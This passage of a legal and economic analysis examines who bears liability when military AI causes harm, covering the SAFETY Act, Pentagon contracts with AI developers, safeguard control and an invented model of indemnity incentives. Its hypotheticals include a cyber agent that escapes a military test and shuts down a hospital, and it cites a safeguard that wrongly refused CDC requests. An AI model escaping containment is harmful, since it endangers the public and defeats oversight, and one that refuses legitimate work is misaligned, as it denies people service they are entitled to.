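A Designation lasts five to eight years, typically five. Renewal isn't automatic, and the National Law Review advises companies to apply at least six months before expiry. If a seller lets its Designation lapse, new sales are unprotected, but units sold during the term stay protected for as long as they are in use.

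### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired into a music festival from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and injuring hundreds. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue. Victims accused the company of failing to protect the crowd, since Paddock had spent several days bringing an arsenal into his rooms.

In July 2018 MGM filed nine lawsuits against about 2,500 victims, asking federal judges to declare that it owed them nothing (Venable's *Several publications quote Dismas Locaria regarding MGM's legal strategy*, 2018). MGM relied on the approval that DHS had given its security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation (Pashkoff, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, 2018). If only the seller of an approved service can be sued, then MGM, as the seller's customer, is protected. Robert Eglet,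 a lawyer for hundreds of the victims, called the claim "outrageous" and argued that the Act protected the security firm, not MGM (Buildings' *MGM and Mandalay Bay Shooting Victims Reach Settlement*).

For the Act to apply, the Secretary of Homeland Security must also determine that the event was an "act of terrorism", which the Secretary had not done when MGM sued. Courthouse News notes that investigators never identified a motive, but the statutory definition doesn't mention motive. A mass shooting arguably meets that definition, which requires an unlawful act that harms people, property or entities in the United States and uses methods designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss.

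No court ruled on the argument. In 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million without admitting liability, and a judge approved it the following year. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that insurers paid $751 million and MGM $49 million, or about 6 percent. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, its authors knew of no other cases in which anyone had raised the Act as a defense. Courts had therefore not decided whether customers share the seller's protection, whether a defendant can use the Act before the Secretary acts, or how the presumption works at trial. The Act may have strengthened MGM's bargaining position, but nobody can tell by how much.

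### Why the Act comes before indemnity

DHS believes Congress meant the Act to reduce the need for indemnities under Public Law 85-804. A February 2003 executive order made this a rule, which now appears in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Before a civilian agency indemnifies a product that DHS has designated or could designate, the Secretary of Homeland Security must advise whether SAFETY Act protection would be appropriate, and the White House budget director must approve the indemnity.

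The Pentagon can skip both steps if the Secretary of Defense considers the Act and finds the indemnity necessary. The rule covers anything that DHS could designate, so a contractor can't avoid it by not applying for designation. A contractor that thinks the Act doesn't fit its product can ask DHS for a letter confirming that.

Trying the Act first saves the government money at the victims' expense. After the $400 million attack, an indemnity could have covered everything above the seller's insurance, while the Act leaves that part of the loss unpaid. The two can also cover different risks of the same product. The seller of an interceptor that destroys drones with explosives might need the Act for attacks the interceptor fails to stop and an indemnity for explosions in storage.

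### Which military AI cases qualify

The Act covers only technology that someone designed, modified or bought for the specific purpose of countering terrorism. An AI model built to analyze satellite images in any war probably fails that test. The protection also applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

| Event | Does the Act limit the developer's liability? |
|---|---|
| Targeting software misidentifies a vehicle abroad, and an American strike kills civilians | No, because the strike is not a terrorist act and the harm occurs abroad |
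| A driverless vehicle kills a soldier in training | No, because it is an accident |
| A cyber agent escapes from a military test and shuts down a hospital | No, because nobody attacked the hospital |
| A terrorist's drone gets past an approved AI detection system and hits spectators at an air show on an American base | Yes, if the Secretary declares an act of terrorism |
| The same system, with no attack under way, jams a medical helicopter, which crashes | No |
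| Terrorists attack an American base overseas that uses the system | Only if the attack also causes harm in the United States, which DHS takes to include financial harm |

The Act pairs "response" with "recovery", which suggests that it means emergency work after a terrorist attack. A developer of targeting software might argue that a strike on the group behind the attack is also a "response", but relatives of the civilians it killed would be suing over the strike rather than the attack.

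The difference in liability between the two air base cases could also distort design choices. The developer's liability is capped if the detection system misses a real attack, but the developer could owe full damages if the system raises a false alarm and someone dies. A developer that cared only about liability would therefore set the system to raise fewer alarms and miss more drones, the opposite of what Congress wanted. The base would probably stop buying a system that missed drones, but the law itself gives the developer no reason to balance the two errors sensibly.

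### How good is the review?

The review examines evidence, which the indemnity process does not guarantee for AI. DHS asks how often the product works and how often it fails. A developer that had skipped realistic testing would struggle to answer, so the prospect of protection gives developers a reason to test.

But the Department of Homeland Security bases its review mostly on the documents in the application record, and its *FAQs* state that it will not receive samples of the technology. It has adopted no technical standards for judging applications. It may consult outside experts or run its own studies, but it doesn't have to. A lack of scientific studies does not by itself disqualify an application, although the company must still offer some evidence that the product works.

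Outsiders can't check the result because DHS treats the whole application as confidential, including the fact that a company applied. To overcome the presumption, a victim has to prove deliberate deceit in a file the public has never seen. Military applications would be even more awkward, since much of the evidence would be classified and the application website can't accept classified documents.

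### A model that keeps changing

Under an earlier version of the regulations, a seller automatically lost its protection if it made a change without DHS's approval that could significantly reduce the product's safety or effectiveness. Companies and the American Bar Association objected that a plaintiff could later portray a routine change as a significant one. DHS dropped the rule in 2006. Sellers must now report a change only if it takes the product outside the description in its approval, and approval never ends automatically or retroactively.

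For AI, whether a developer must report an update depends largely on how detailed that description is. Suppose DHS has approved "software that detects firearms in video", and a new version is better in daylight but misses twice as many guns at night. The developer could argue that it has nothing to report, because the new version still fits the description. DHS can put performance criteria in a Designation, and a minimum detection rate at night would make this update reportable. But in 2006 it said that it generally did not intend to impose conditions.

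When a seller reports a change, DHS has 60 days to respond, though it can pause that period to ask for information. If DHS doesn't respond in time, the regulations treat the change as approved. A developer that reported an update every month would have about two under review at any time and would submit 60 over a five-year term. An understaffed office could approve most of them by failing to respond.

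A seller keeps its protection when a customer changes the technology after the sale, unless the seller agreed to the change. For example, a developer stays protected if a military unit lowers the detection threshold on its own. That is reasonable because the developer didn't make the choice.

For products that need field trials, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offers a temporary Designation, normally for no more than 36 months, which it can withdraw at any time. According to DHS's *FAQs*, applicants should include a test plan with realistic environments and methods for making and verifying changes. The temporary Designation suits a model still in development better than an ordinary one does, but it covers only attacks during the trial period.

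DHS also has experience approving processes rather than fixed products. A company that provides a security service must show that it follows a documented, repeatable process and that its results should stay good. An AI developer could likewise submit its procedure for testing each update. DHS would then need to know whether the developer kept following it. In some circumstances, the regulations allow DHS to inspect or audit customers who use a product, but they set up no routine inspection of sellers between approval and renewal.

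## What military AI contracts say about control and risk

The nuclear and anti-terrorism laws do not cover most military uses of AI, so a developer worried about injury claims has to rely on the contractor defenses and its own contract. The published parts of the Pentagon's main AI agreements include considerable detail on who controls a model's safeguards but almost nothing on who pays if the model hurts someone. Control still affects liability, because *Boyle* and *Hencely* both depend on whether the military or the company made the decision that led to the harm.

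### Four agreements from 2025

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) presented the awards as a way to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI. All four are other transaction agreements for prototypes, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The Pentagon announced a value of up to $200 million each, while the database lists a potential value of just under $2 million each. A developer could therefore earn far less than $200 million, with no cap on what an injured person can claim from it.

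Some of the companies that signed do not train the models themselves. OpenAI and Google each signed through a separate company for public-sector work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* named xAI as a winner, but the matching agreement in the database is with AIQ Phase LLC, apparently xAI's contracting entity. Anthropic signed in its own name.

If a subsidiary signs the contract, the parent company that trained the model might find it harder to use the government contractor defense, and an indemnity that names only the subsidiary might not cover the parent.

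### What the released papers show

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act made more than 400 pages of contract documents public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the documents but mentions no terms on indemnity, liability or warranty.

The agreements may still contain one. The government blacked out much of the text, including descriptions of products it later added to the agreements. It had also released OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not the other companies' equivalents.

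Some terms may be in documents that a request for government records would not reach. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a prime contractor builds a developer's model into its own platform, a private agreement between the two companies may govern how the military can use the model. Such an agreement could also divide the cost of lawsuits between them. But under *Hercules*, developers without a government indemnity clause have little hope of reimbursement from the government.

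The companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to run exercises forecasting the risks of future ones. Records of those briefings could help a developer show that it had warned the government about a danger, as *Boyle* requires. They would be weaker evidence if they contained only general predictions and no specific faults, such as the model confusing water trucks with rocket launchers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts have so far included little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products.

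A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement lets the company place its engineers with military units, including combatant commands. Embedded engineers could pass on warnings quickly. But OpenAI would then find it harder to claim it didn't know about a failure its own engineer had seen, and a victim could sue over the engineer's mistakes. The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI contract documents have no such section.

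### The "any lawful use" instruction

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order was part of an AI strategy that also directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this second instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits the military.

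Developers largely complied, and in May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, agreed to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Hegseth's strategy also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model follows human intentions. A developer might quote this in court as a military decision to trade safety for speed, the kind of decision *Boyle* protects, but it probably would not satisfy *Boyle*'s approval condition because it does not approve a particular design.

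A developer that agrees to any lawful use of its model loses an argument against liability. If a contract bans using the model to select targets and the military does it anyway, the developer can argue that the military misused the product. A developer that has accepted every lawful use can hardly claim that targeting was unforeseeable, though it could still argue that an unlawful strike was misuse.

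### OpenAI's safety layer

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that leaves the company some control over its system. The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", the safeguards around the model. The model runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI can run and update classifiers that screen how people use the model, and its security-cleared staff stay involved.

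Only excerpts of the contract are public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the two sides had not yet formally signed some added wording on surveillance. The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language and received none.

The excerpts do not specify what happens if the safety layer blocks a lawful request. Tillipman calls this an unresolved tension and thinks Hegseth's strategy suggests the Pentagon's answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". A safeguard may not last if it depends on the customer's willingness to tolerate it. If it is removed, the developer should record who removed it and why.

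One published sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before deployment, but does not identify who must do it. If the developer agreed to do the testing and skipped it, a victim could argue, as Hencely did, that the company had broken the military's instructions. If testing was the Pentagon's duty, the developer would blame the Pentagon.

If the government broke its promises, the published remedy would be for OpenAI to end the contract, which would not compensate anyone and might not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Other transaction agreements also fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, the usual route for contractors' claims, so a developer has only the dispute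 procedures it negotiated.

### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

The released documents include a version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

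An OpenAI spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in an earlier draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon had first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

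OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it, and the lawyer's retraction does not settle the question.

If a model helped rank a hospital as a target and the victims' families argued that it should have refused, a developer with this clause in its contract could reply that the government had asked for fewer refusals. This defense would be fairly weak, because "minimal" sets no number and leaves the developer to choose which refusals to remove. A list of 500 kinds of request that the model must always answer would be much closer to the precise specifications *Boyle* requires. A developer that rejected the clause would keep its own refusals, and a court would judge it on how carefully it had designed them.

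### Anthropic's limits existed only on paper

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic produced the most detailed public evidence about who controls an AI model used by the military. The Pentagon justified labeling the company a supply-chain risk partly by arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government had backed away from that claim by the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

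The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. It also could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

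This arrangement would help a developer in a lawsuit over an accident. Each model stays the same after delivery, and the military and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for operations, so an injured person would probably be suing over the same version that the government had tested. But the developer still trained the model, and being unable to see it in use doesn't excuse careless work beforehand.

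In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also explained why the company thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. If the military had gone ahead anyway, Anthropic could have used the emails to show that officials knew the danger and chose to accept it. The emails would be less useful in the strike case, where an officer approves the target and the weapon is not fully autonomous.

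According to a senior Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. A developer that did hold such a veto would take on a serious legal risk, because if it approved a use by telephone an hour before a strike, it could no longer easily describe the strike as the military's decision alone.

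Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. As the Agent Orange case showed, a developer that obeyed such an order would have a strong defense but no promise that the government would reimburse its legal bill.

The court rulings settle less about safeguards than the publicity might suggest. On August 27, the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had misused one procurement law, but it accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. On September 25, the D.C. appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic's challenge to a separate designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according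 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. Developers may quote this in injury cases to argue that the military, not the supplier, decides which risks to accept. But the court was deciding whom the Pentagon could exclude as a supplier, not who should compensate an injured person.

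Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable because commanders need to know that their tools will work. But a military that insists on full control for this reason also strengthens the argument that it should pay for the harm when it uses that control badly.

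### Who is responsible when a safeguard fails

A developer that keeps control of its safeguards looks more responsible in a lawsuit when they fail. If the military orders the developer to remove them, any resulting harm looks more like the military's own doing. The developer's prospects in the strike case would depend on which part of the system failed and who controlled it.

| What went wrong | The developer's defense |
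|---|---|
| A filter that the developer runs and updates let through a request to target a marked hospital | Weak, because the developer designed and operated the filter |
| The military ordered the filter removed after the developer explained in writing what it prevented | Strong, because the military knowingly made the choice |
| The developer left the filter out because the contract allowed any lawful use, though nobody had asked it to | Weak, because permission to use a model is not an order to change it |
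| The filter wrongly blocked an officer's request to check a list of protected sites | Weak, because the developer chose what to block |
| The model mistook a water truck for a rocket launcher because of gaps in its training images | Weak, unless the military knew about that particular gap and accepted it |

Safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A developer that keeps control of a safeguard can therefore face claims for blocking too much as well as too little.

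A developer with a weak contractor defense might still win if it built a well-tested filter, because a filter that fails once in 100,000 requests may show reasonable care. Without a filter, the developer could be worse off if a jury decided that any careful company would have built one.

The military's order also has to reflect a real decision. An official who deletes a safeguard without understanding it may have given only the rubber-stamp approval that Justice Brennan warned about. The Pentagon may have trouble reviewing such changes more carefully. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten positions by February 2026.

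### Rules under consideration

Congress and the agencies have proposed several rules on military and government AI. None is known to specify who pays for injuries, but each could affect a lawsuit.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It has no provision on liability, indemnity, immunity or damages.

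Under S. 4656, the military could not deploy AI for lethal targeting and other "high-consequence" purposes until a senior official confirmed in writing that the department had met certain requirements. These include realistic testing, records of known limitations and failure modes, and logs that investigators could use. The written confirmation would help developers show that the government had considered a specific weakness and accepted it. The required tests could also help some victims get past the government's discretionary function exception, though not the strike victims, whose claims face other bars.

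The approval rule would probably not cover the other two test cases, an autonomous vehicle exercise on a base and a cyber agent's trial on a closed network. It applies to operational deployment, which the bill defines to exclude testing and training in a controlled environment.

S. 4656 would also require developers to report the theft of a model within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities or dangerous behavior within seven days of discovery. That would make known flaws harder to hide. But because the duty begins with discovery, it would give developers a reason not to test, as *Boyle*'s warning condition does. The reporting section waives no legal protection, so a developer that reported a flaw would keep its defenses, and the government could still claim secrecy.

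In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the narrower Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent describes the bill as having similar reporting deadlines but no liability term. It would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, which would include the 2025 agreements if regulators counted their maximum value instead of the money paid. At least every 90 days, a company would have to certify that the information it gave the Pentagon was still accurate. A knowingly false certification could lead to a False Claims Act suit even if nobody had been hurt.

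In May, a House subcommittee included a broader program for reporting AI incidents in its draft of the annual defense bill. The program would cover events in which AI causes unintended harm or operates outside approved limits, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). Someone who reported in good faith would not face "adverse contract action" because of the report alone. That would protect a company's contracts but not shield it from a victim's lawsuit, in which the report might become evidence. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill in October, so the program was not yet law, and the final bill might not include it.

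The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" standard beyond the military. In March 2026, Tillipman reported that the proposed clause would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If a model answered a request that its developer would otherwise have blocked, the developer could argue that federal rules had required the answer. That argument would be stronger than pointing to a vague promise of minimal refusals, but some federal courts might not accept it for a civilian contract.

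## How protection changes the developer's choice of safeguards

The published parts of the Pentagon's AI agreements leave open who pays when a model causes harm. This matters for safety because a company that weighs only money will buy a safeguard if the safeguard saves it more than it costs. The company won't count harm that falls on victims or the government. A hypothetical example shows how much each kind of protection can change the company's decision.

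### An invented developer

Suppose a developer worth $2 billion supplies the military with a cyber agent like the one in the network case. If the agent escapes, it causes $10 billion of harm. The developer can choose between no safeguards, basic ones such as standard testing, and strong ones that include constant monitoring and a separate shutdown control. The figures in this example are invented, and the amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

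| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Basic | 5 | 1% | 100 | 105 |
| Strong | 20 | 0.4% | 40 | 60 |

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by $10 billion. Strong safeguards are clearly the best choice for society.

The developer's calculation is different because it cannot lose more than the $2 billion it has. Assume for now that victims win after every accident, even if the developer was careful. Without safeguards, the developer expects to lose 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. With basic safeguards, it spends $5 million and expects to lose $20 million, for a total of $25 million. With strong safeguards, it spends $20 million and expects to lose $8 million, for a total of $28 million. The developer therefore picks basic safeguards, even though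 strong ones would cost $15 million more and prevent another $60 million of expected harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. With basic safeguards, the hypothetical developer would pay a fair premium of $100 million a year to insure the full $10 billion, and $80 million of that would cover harm it would not have to pay for if uninsured.

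The same calculation applies to any amount the developer stands to lose in an accident. If that amount is below $500 million, the developer buys no safeguards. Between $500 million and $2.5 billion it buys basic ones, and only above $2.5 billion does it buy strong ones. Most arguments about protecting contractors are, in effect, about which of these ranges a company falls into.

### Adding an indemnity

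The next table gives the developer's own yearly cost, again in millions of dollars, under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | None | Basic | Strong | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no indemnity | 40 | 25 | 28 | Basic |
| Indemnity for everything, no conditions | 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| Indemnity for everything, but only with strong safeguards | 40 | 25 | 20 | Strong |
| Developer pays the first $600 million, no conditions | 12 | 11 | 22.4 | Basic |
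| Developer pays the first $400 million, no conditions | 8 | 9 | 21.6 | None |
| No indemnity, and victims win only 20% of suits | 8 | 9 | 21.6 | None |

An unconditional indemnity is the worst arrangement for safety. The developer drops even its basic safeguards, which doubles the yearly risk from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the government takes on an expected cost of $200 million a year.

Making the indemnity conditional reverses this. The developer now saves $5 million a year by choosing strong safeguards, and the government's expected bill is $40 million. Victims also do better, because they receive everything the court awards. Under full liability with basic safeguards, they could expect to miss out on $80 million a year in compensation because the developer would run out of money.

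*Catastrophic Liability* similarly proposes linking caps on liability to certification of a developer's safety practices. It models this on the Price-Anderson Act, which it interprets as evidence that a cap can lead companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. For the developer, a conditional cap works much like a conditional indemnity, but victims are not compensated for losses above the cap.

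If indemnity has no conditions attached, making the developer pay the first $600 million of losses keeps basic safeguards in place. No retained layer could get this developer to choose strong safeguards, because the layer would have to exceed $2.5 billion and the company has only $2 billion.

### Care that nobody can check

The conditional indemnity assumes that the government can tell whether the safeguards are strong. Shavell found that whether insurance makes people more or less careful depends on this kind of knowledge. A company with compulsory full insurance takes the right amount of care if its insurer can observe that care and charge accordingly, but takes none if the insurer can't. Shavell's example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant, whose insurer may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a shutdown control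 exists, but would find it hard to judge how thoughtfully engineers chose test cases.

Suppose $2 million of the $20 million spent on strong safeguards goes to careful work that no inspector could verify, and that skipping it raises the yearly risk from 0.4 percent to 0.8 percent. With a complete indemnity, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the work, while expected harm rises by $40 million. If the developer must cover the first part of any loss itself, and that part exceeds $500 million, skipping the work raises its expected payments by more than the $2 million it saves. If that part exceeds $1.25 billion, however, the developer would do better to turn down the indemnity and keep its basic safeguards. Between those amounts, the developer has reason to accept an indemnity that requires strong safeguards, and to do the work an inspector can't verify.

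An indemnity also differs from insurance because the developer doesn't pay for it. With compulsory insurance priced on its safeguards, the developer would pay a $40 million premium on top of $20 million for strong safeguards, so it would only take on work that earns it more than $60 million. With an indemnity, it takes on work that earns it just over $20 million. The government bears the remaining $40 million and might still judge the agent worth having, but the official who buys the agent may never see that cost.

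Insurance requirements can shut out companies with few assets, as Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A start-up that could afford strong safeguards and a fair premium might still be unable to find an insurer willing to cover $10 billion.

### Liability worth escaping

The example so far assumes that victims win every suit. Victims of military AI usually won't, because of the defenses and secrecy rules they face. If they win only one suit in five, the developer's expected payment after an accident falls from $2 billion to $400 million, and the developer buys no safeguards even without an indemnity.

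The conditional indemnity would not help much either. The developer would have to spend $20 million on strong safeguards to avoid a total cost of $8 million, so it would decline. At a success rate *p*, basic safeguards cost the developer 5 + 20*p* million dollars, while strong safeguards with the indemnity cost 20 million. The indemnity is cheaper for the developer only if *p* is above 75 percent.

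An offer of indemnity can therefore persuade a developer to build safeguards only if the developer faces enough liability to want protection from it. In the strike case, the relatives' chances of winning are almost certainly far below 75 percent, even after *Hencely*. The patients in the network case have better prospects, though a developer might still doubt that three suits in four would succeed. If Congress gave contractors broad immunity and then offered them indemnity in return for safeguards, the offer would have lost most of its appeal.

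The government can still pay for safeguards directly. Under full liability, the developer's costs are $3 million a year higher with strong safeguards than with basic ones, so a contract that required strong safeguards and paid slightly more than that would be enough. When victims win one suit in five, the contract would have to pay about $13.6 million. Both amounts are small compared with the harm prevented. The requirement changes the developer's behavior, and an indemnity is one way to pay for it. Unlike a direct payment, an indemnity also compensates victims, provided they can win their suits.

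In this example, a low success rate for lawsuits and a shortage of assets have the same effect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* shows that their effects can differ when a safeguard reduces the size of an accident instead of its likelihood. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and a shutdown control would cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. The developer with $2 billion would lose everything either way, so the control saves it nothing. A company with ample money whose victims win one suit in five would expect to save $10 million a year. Making a developer pay a percentage of each loss may therefore do more to encourage safeguards that limit the size of accidents than making it pay losses up to a fixed amount.

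### When victims must prove carelessness

The example also assumed that the developer pays even if it was careful, but many real claims would be for negligence. If courts treated strong safeguards as reasonable care and never made mistakes, a developer that had them would owe nothing. It would face costs of 40, 25 and 20, as under the conditional indemnity, and would choose strong safeguards. Shavell showed that when companies lack assets, negligence generally gives them a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking care removes the liability altogether.

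Ramakrishnan uses this to argue for a negligence rule in AI cases. Under that rule, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection against ruin. Courts can also demand more than an industry normally does. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugs at the time had none.

Ramakrishnan's illustration also shows the limits of the negligence rule. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 percent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options. This is true of the $50 million option. But without any safeguards the developer expects to lose only $100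 million of its own money, so avoiding damages could not justify spending $200 million, even though that option is by far the best for society.

The rules on causation create a further weakness. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless company pays only for accidents that its carelessness caused. With basic safeguards, the hypothetical developer has a 1 percent chance of an accident, but 0.4 percentage points of that risk would remain even with strong ones. If courts could perfectly identify the accidents that strong safeguards would have prevented, the developer would be liable only for those, which account for the other 0.6 points. Its costs would be 32, 17 and 20, so it would go back to basic safeguards, the least expensive option.

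Negligence law also makes an indemnity less useful to everyone. A careful developer owes nothing, so the government has nothing to reimburse and the victims bear the loss. The indemnity would be worth little to that developer beyond covering its legal bills and protecting it against a jury's mistake.

Indemnity has one benefit that the numbers don't include. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from testing for risks and disclosing them, because the records can help plaintiffs prove that the company knew of a danger and win punitive damages. A developer with an indemnity has less to fear from its own test results. This benefit would disappear if the indemnity excluded harm from known flaws, because the developer could then lose its protection by finding a flaw.

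### Passing the cost on

In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, passing the cost on to the government "substantially if not totally". Justice Brennan answered that, if so, lawsuits would have only a marginal effect on contractors' behavior. If contractors can recover all their losses through higher prices, liability makes military equipment more expensive without making it safer.

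Whether Brennan's point holds depends on when the military pays. Suppose the developer expects $25 million a year in safeguards and damages and adds that to a fixed price. The military pays the expected cost through the price, but the developer still loses $2 billion if the agent escapes and still keeps any money it saves, so its choice of safeguards stays the same. If the military instead reimburses the damages after an accident, that amounts to an unconditional indemnity, and the developer has no financial reason to be careful.

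A developer could also try to recover its losses by charging more on later contracts. But rivals that had not had an accident could underbid it, and a company that had lost all its assets would have no later contracts. Passing on costs therefore probably weakens deterrence without eliminating it, with the least effect where several companies compete for the work.

Under a contract that reimburses costs, the military would pay for the safeguards too, even strong ones, so the developer's choice would depend mostly on what officials would approve.

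A developer with fewer assets can also underbid a safer rival. A rival with more than $10 billion would have to count the full harm, so its cheapest option would be strong safeguards, at a total of $60 million a year. The developer with $2 billion could offer the same agent with basic safeguards for $25 million, partly because victims would bear most of the harm from a large accident. An official who chose the lower bid would get the more dangerous agent. A conditional indemnity open to both companies would remove the smaller company's price advantage, because either could then supply the agent with strong safeguards for $20 million.

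Brennan also doubted that liability would cost the government money overall. If it leads contractors to prevent accidents that kill soldiers, the government avoids losses. This argument is more persuasive for the training case, where the Army pays death benefits and loses a trained soldier, than for the strike case, where the people killed are foreign civilians.

### What the military asks for

The military can insist on safeguards, and it has more power to do so than most customers. Whether it wants them depends on how much of the harm it counts as its own. A military that weighed costs as the developer does would want strong safeguards only if it bore more than $2.5 billion of the $10 billion loss. It might bear close to that much if the agent damaged its own networks, but much less if the agent shut down foreign hospitals. Commanders also have legal and military reasons to avoid harming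 civilians, but these don't appear in a program's budget.

Sometimes the buyer wants a safeguard removed, as the Pentagon did when it sought a model with minimal refusals. Liability does little to protect the safeguard in such cases. Suppose a contract earns the developer $50 million a year before the costs of safeguards and damages, and the military will accept only basic safeguards. Even a developer facing full liability would accept this, because it would still make $25 million a year after those costs.

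The best argument for indemnity is probably that if the military orders a safeguard removed, it should bear the cost of any resulting harm. An indemnity does move the loss from the developer to the government, but it gives the right people an incentive to keep the safeguard only if the office that ordered the removal pays. Under the current system, a large claim would probably go to Congress, years after the official responsible had moved to another job. A developer that could blame the military's order would also have less reason to argue against it.

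### Reputation and lost customers

A developer can also lose sales after an accident. If news of the escape cost the invented company $600 million in civilian sales, its total loss would be $2.6 billion, assuming courts could not take those future sales to pay victims. That is enough to make strong safeguards worthwhile. Under an unconditional indemnity, the company would lose only the $600 million, but it would still buy basic safeguards. An indemnity therefore does less harm when a company depends on public trust than when it sells only to the military.

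Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the payments do. Suits can make internal decisions public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has alleged in court that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. A suit over a classified system would reveal much less. Indemnity still has an advantage over immunity, because it lets a suit go ahead and some facts may come out, whereas immunity can end a suit before the victims see any evidence.

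The fear of losing military contracts may instead discourage safeguards. A company that has watched the Pentagon drop a supplier over its usage limits might remove a safeguard to avoid the same treatment.

### Would developers refuse the work?

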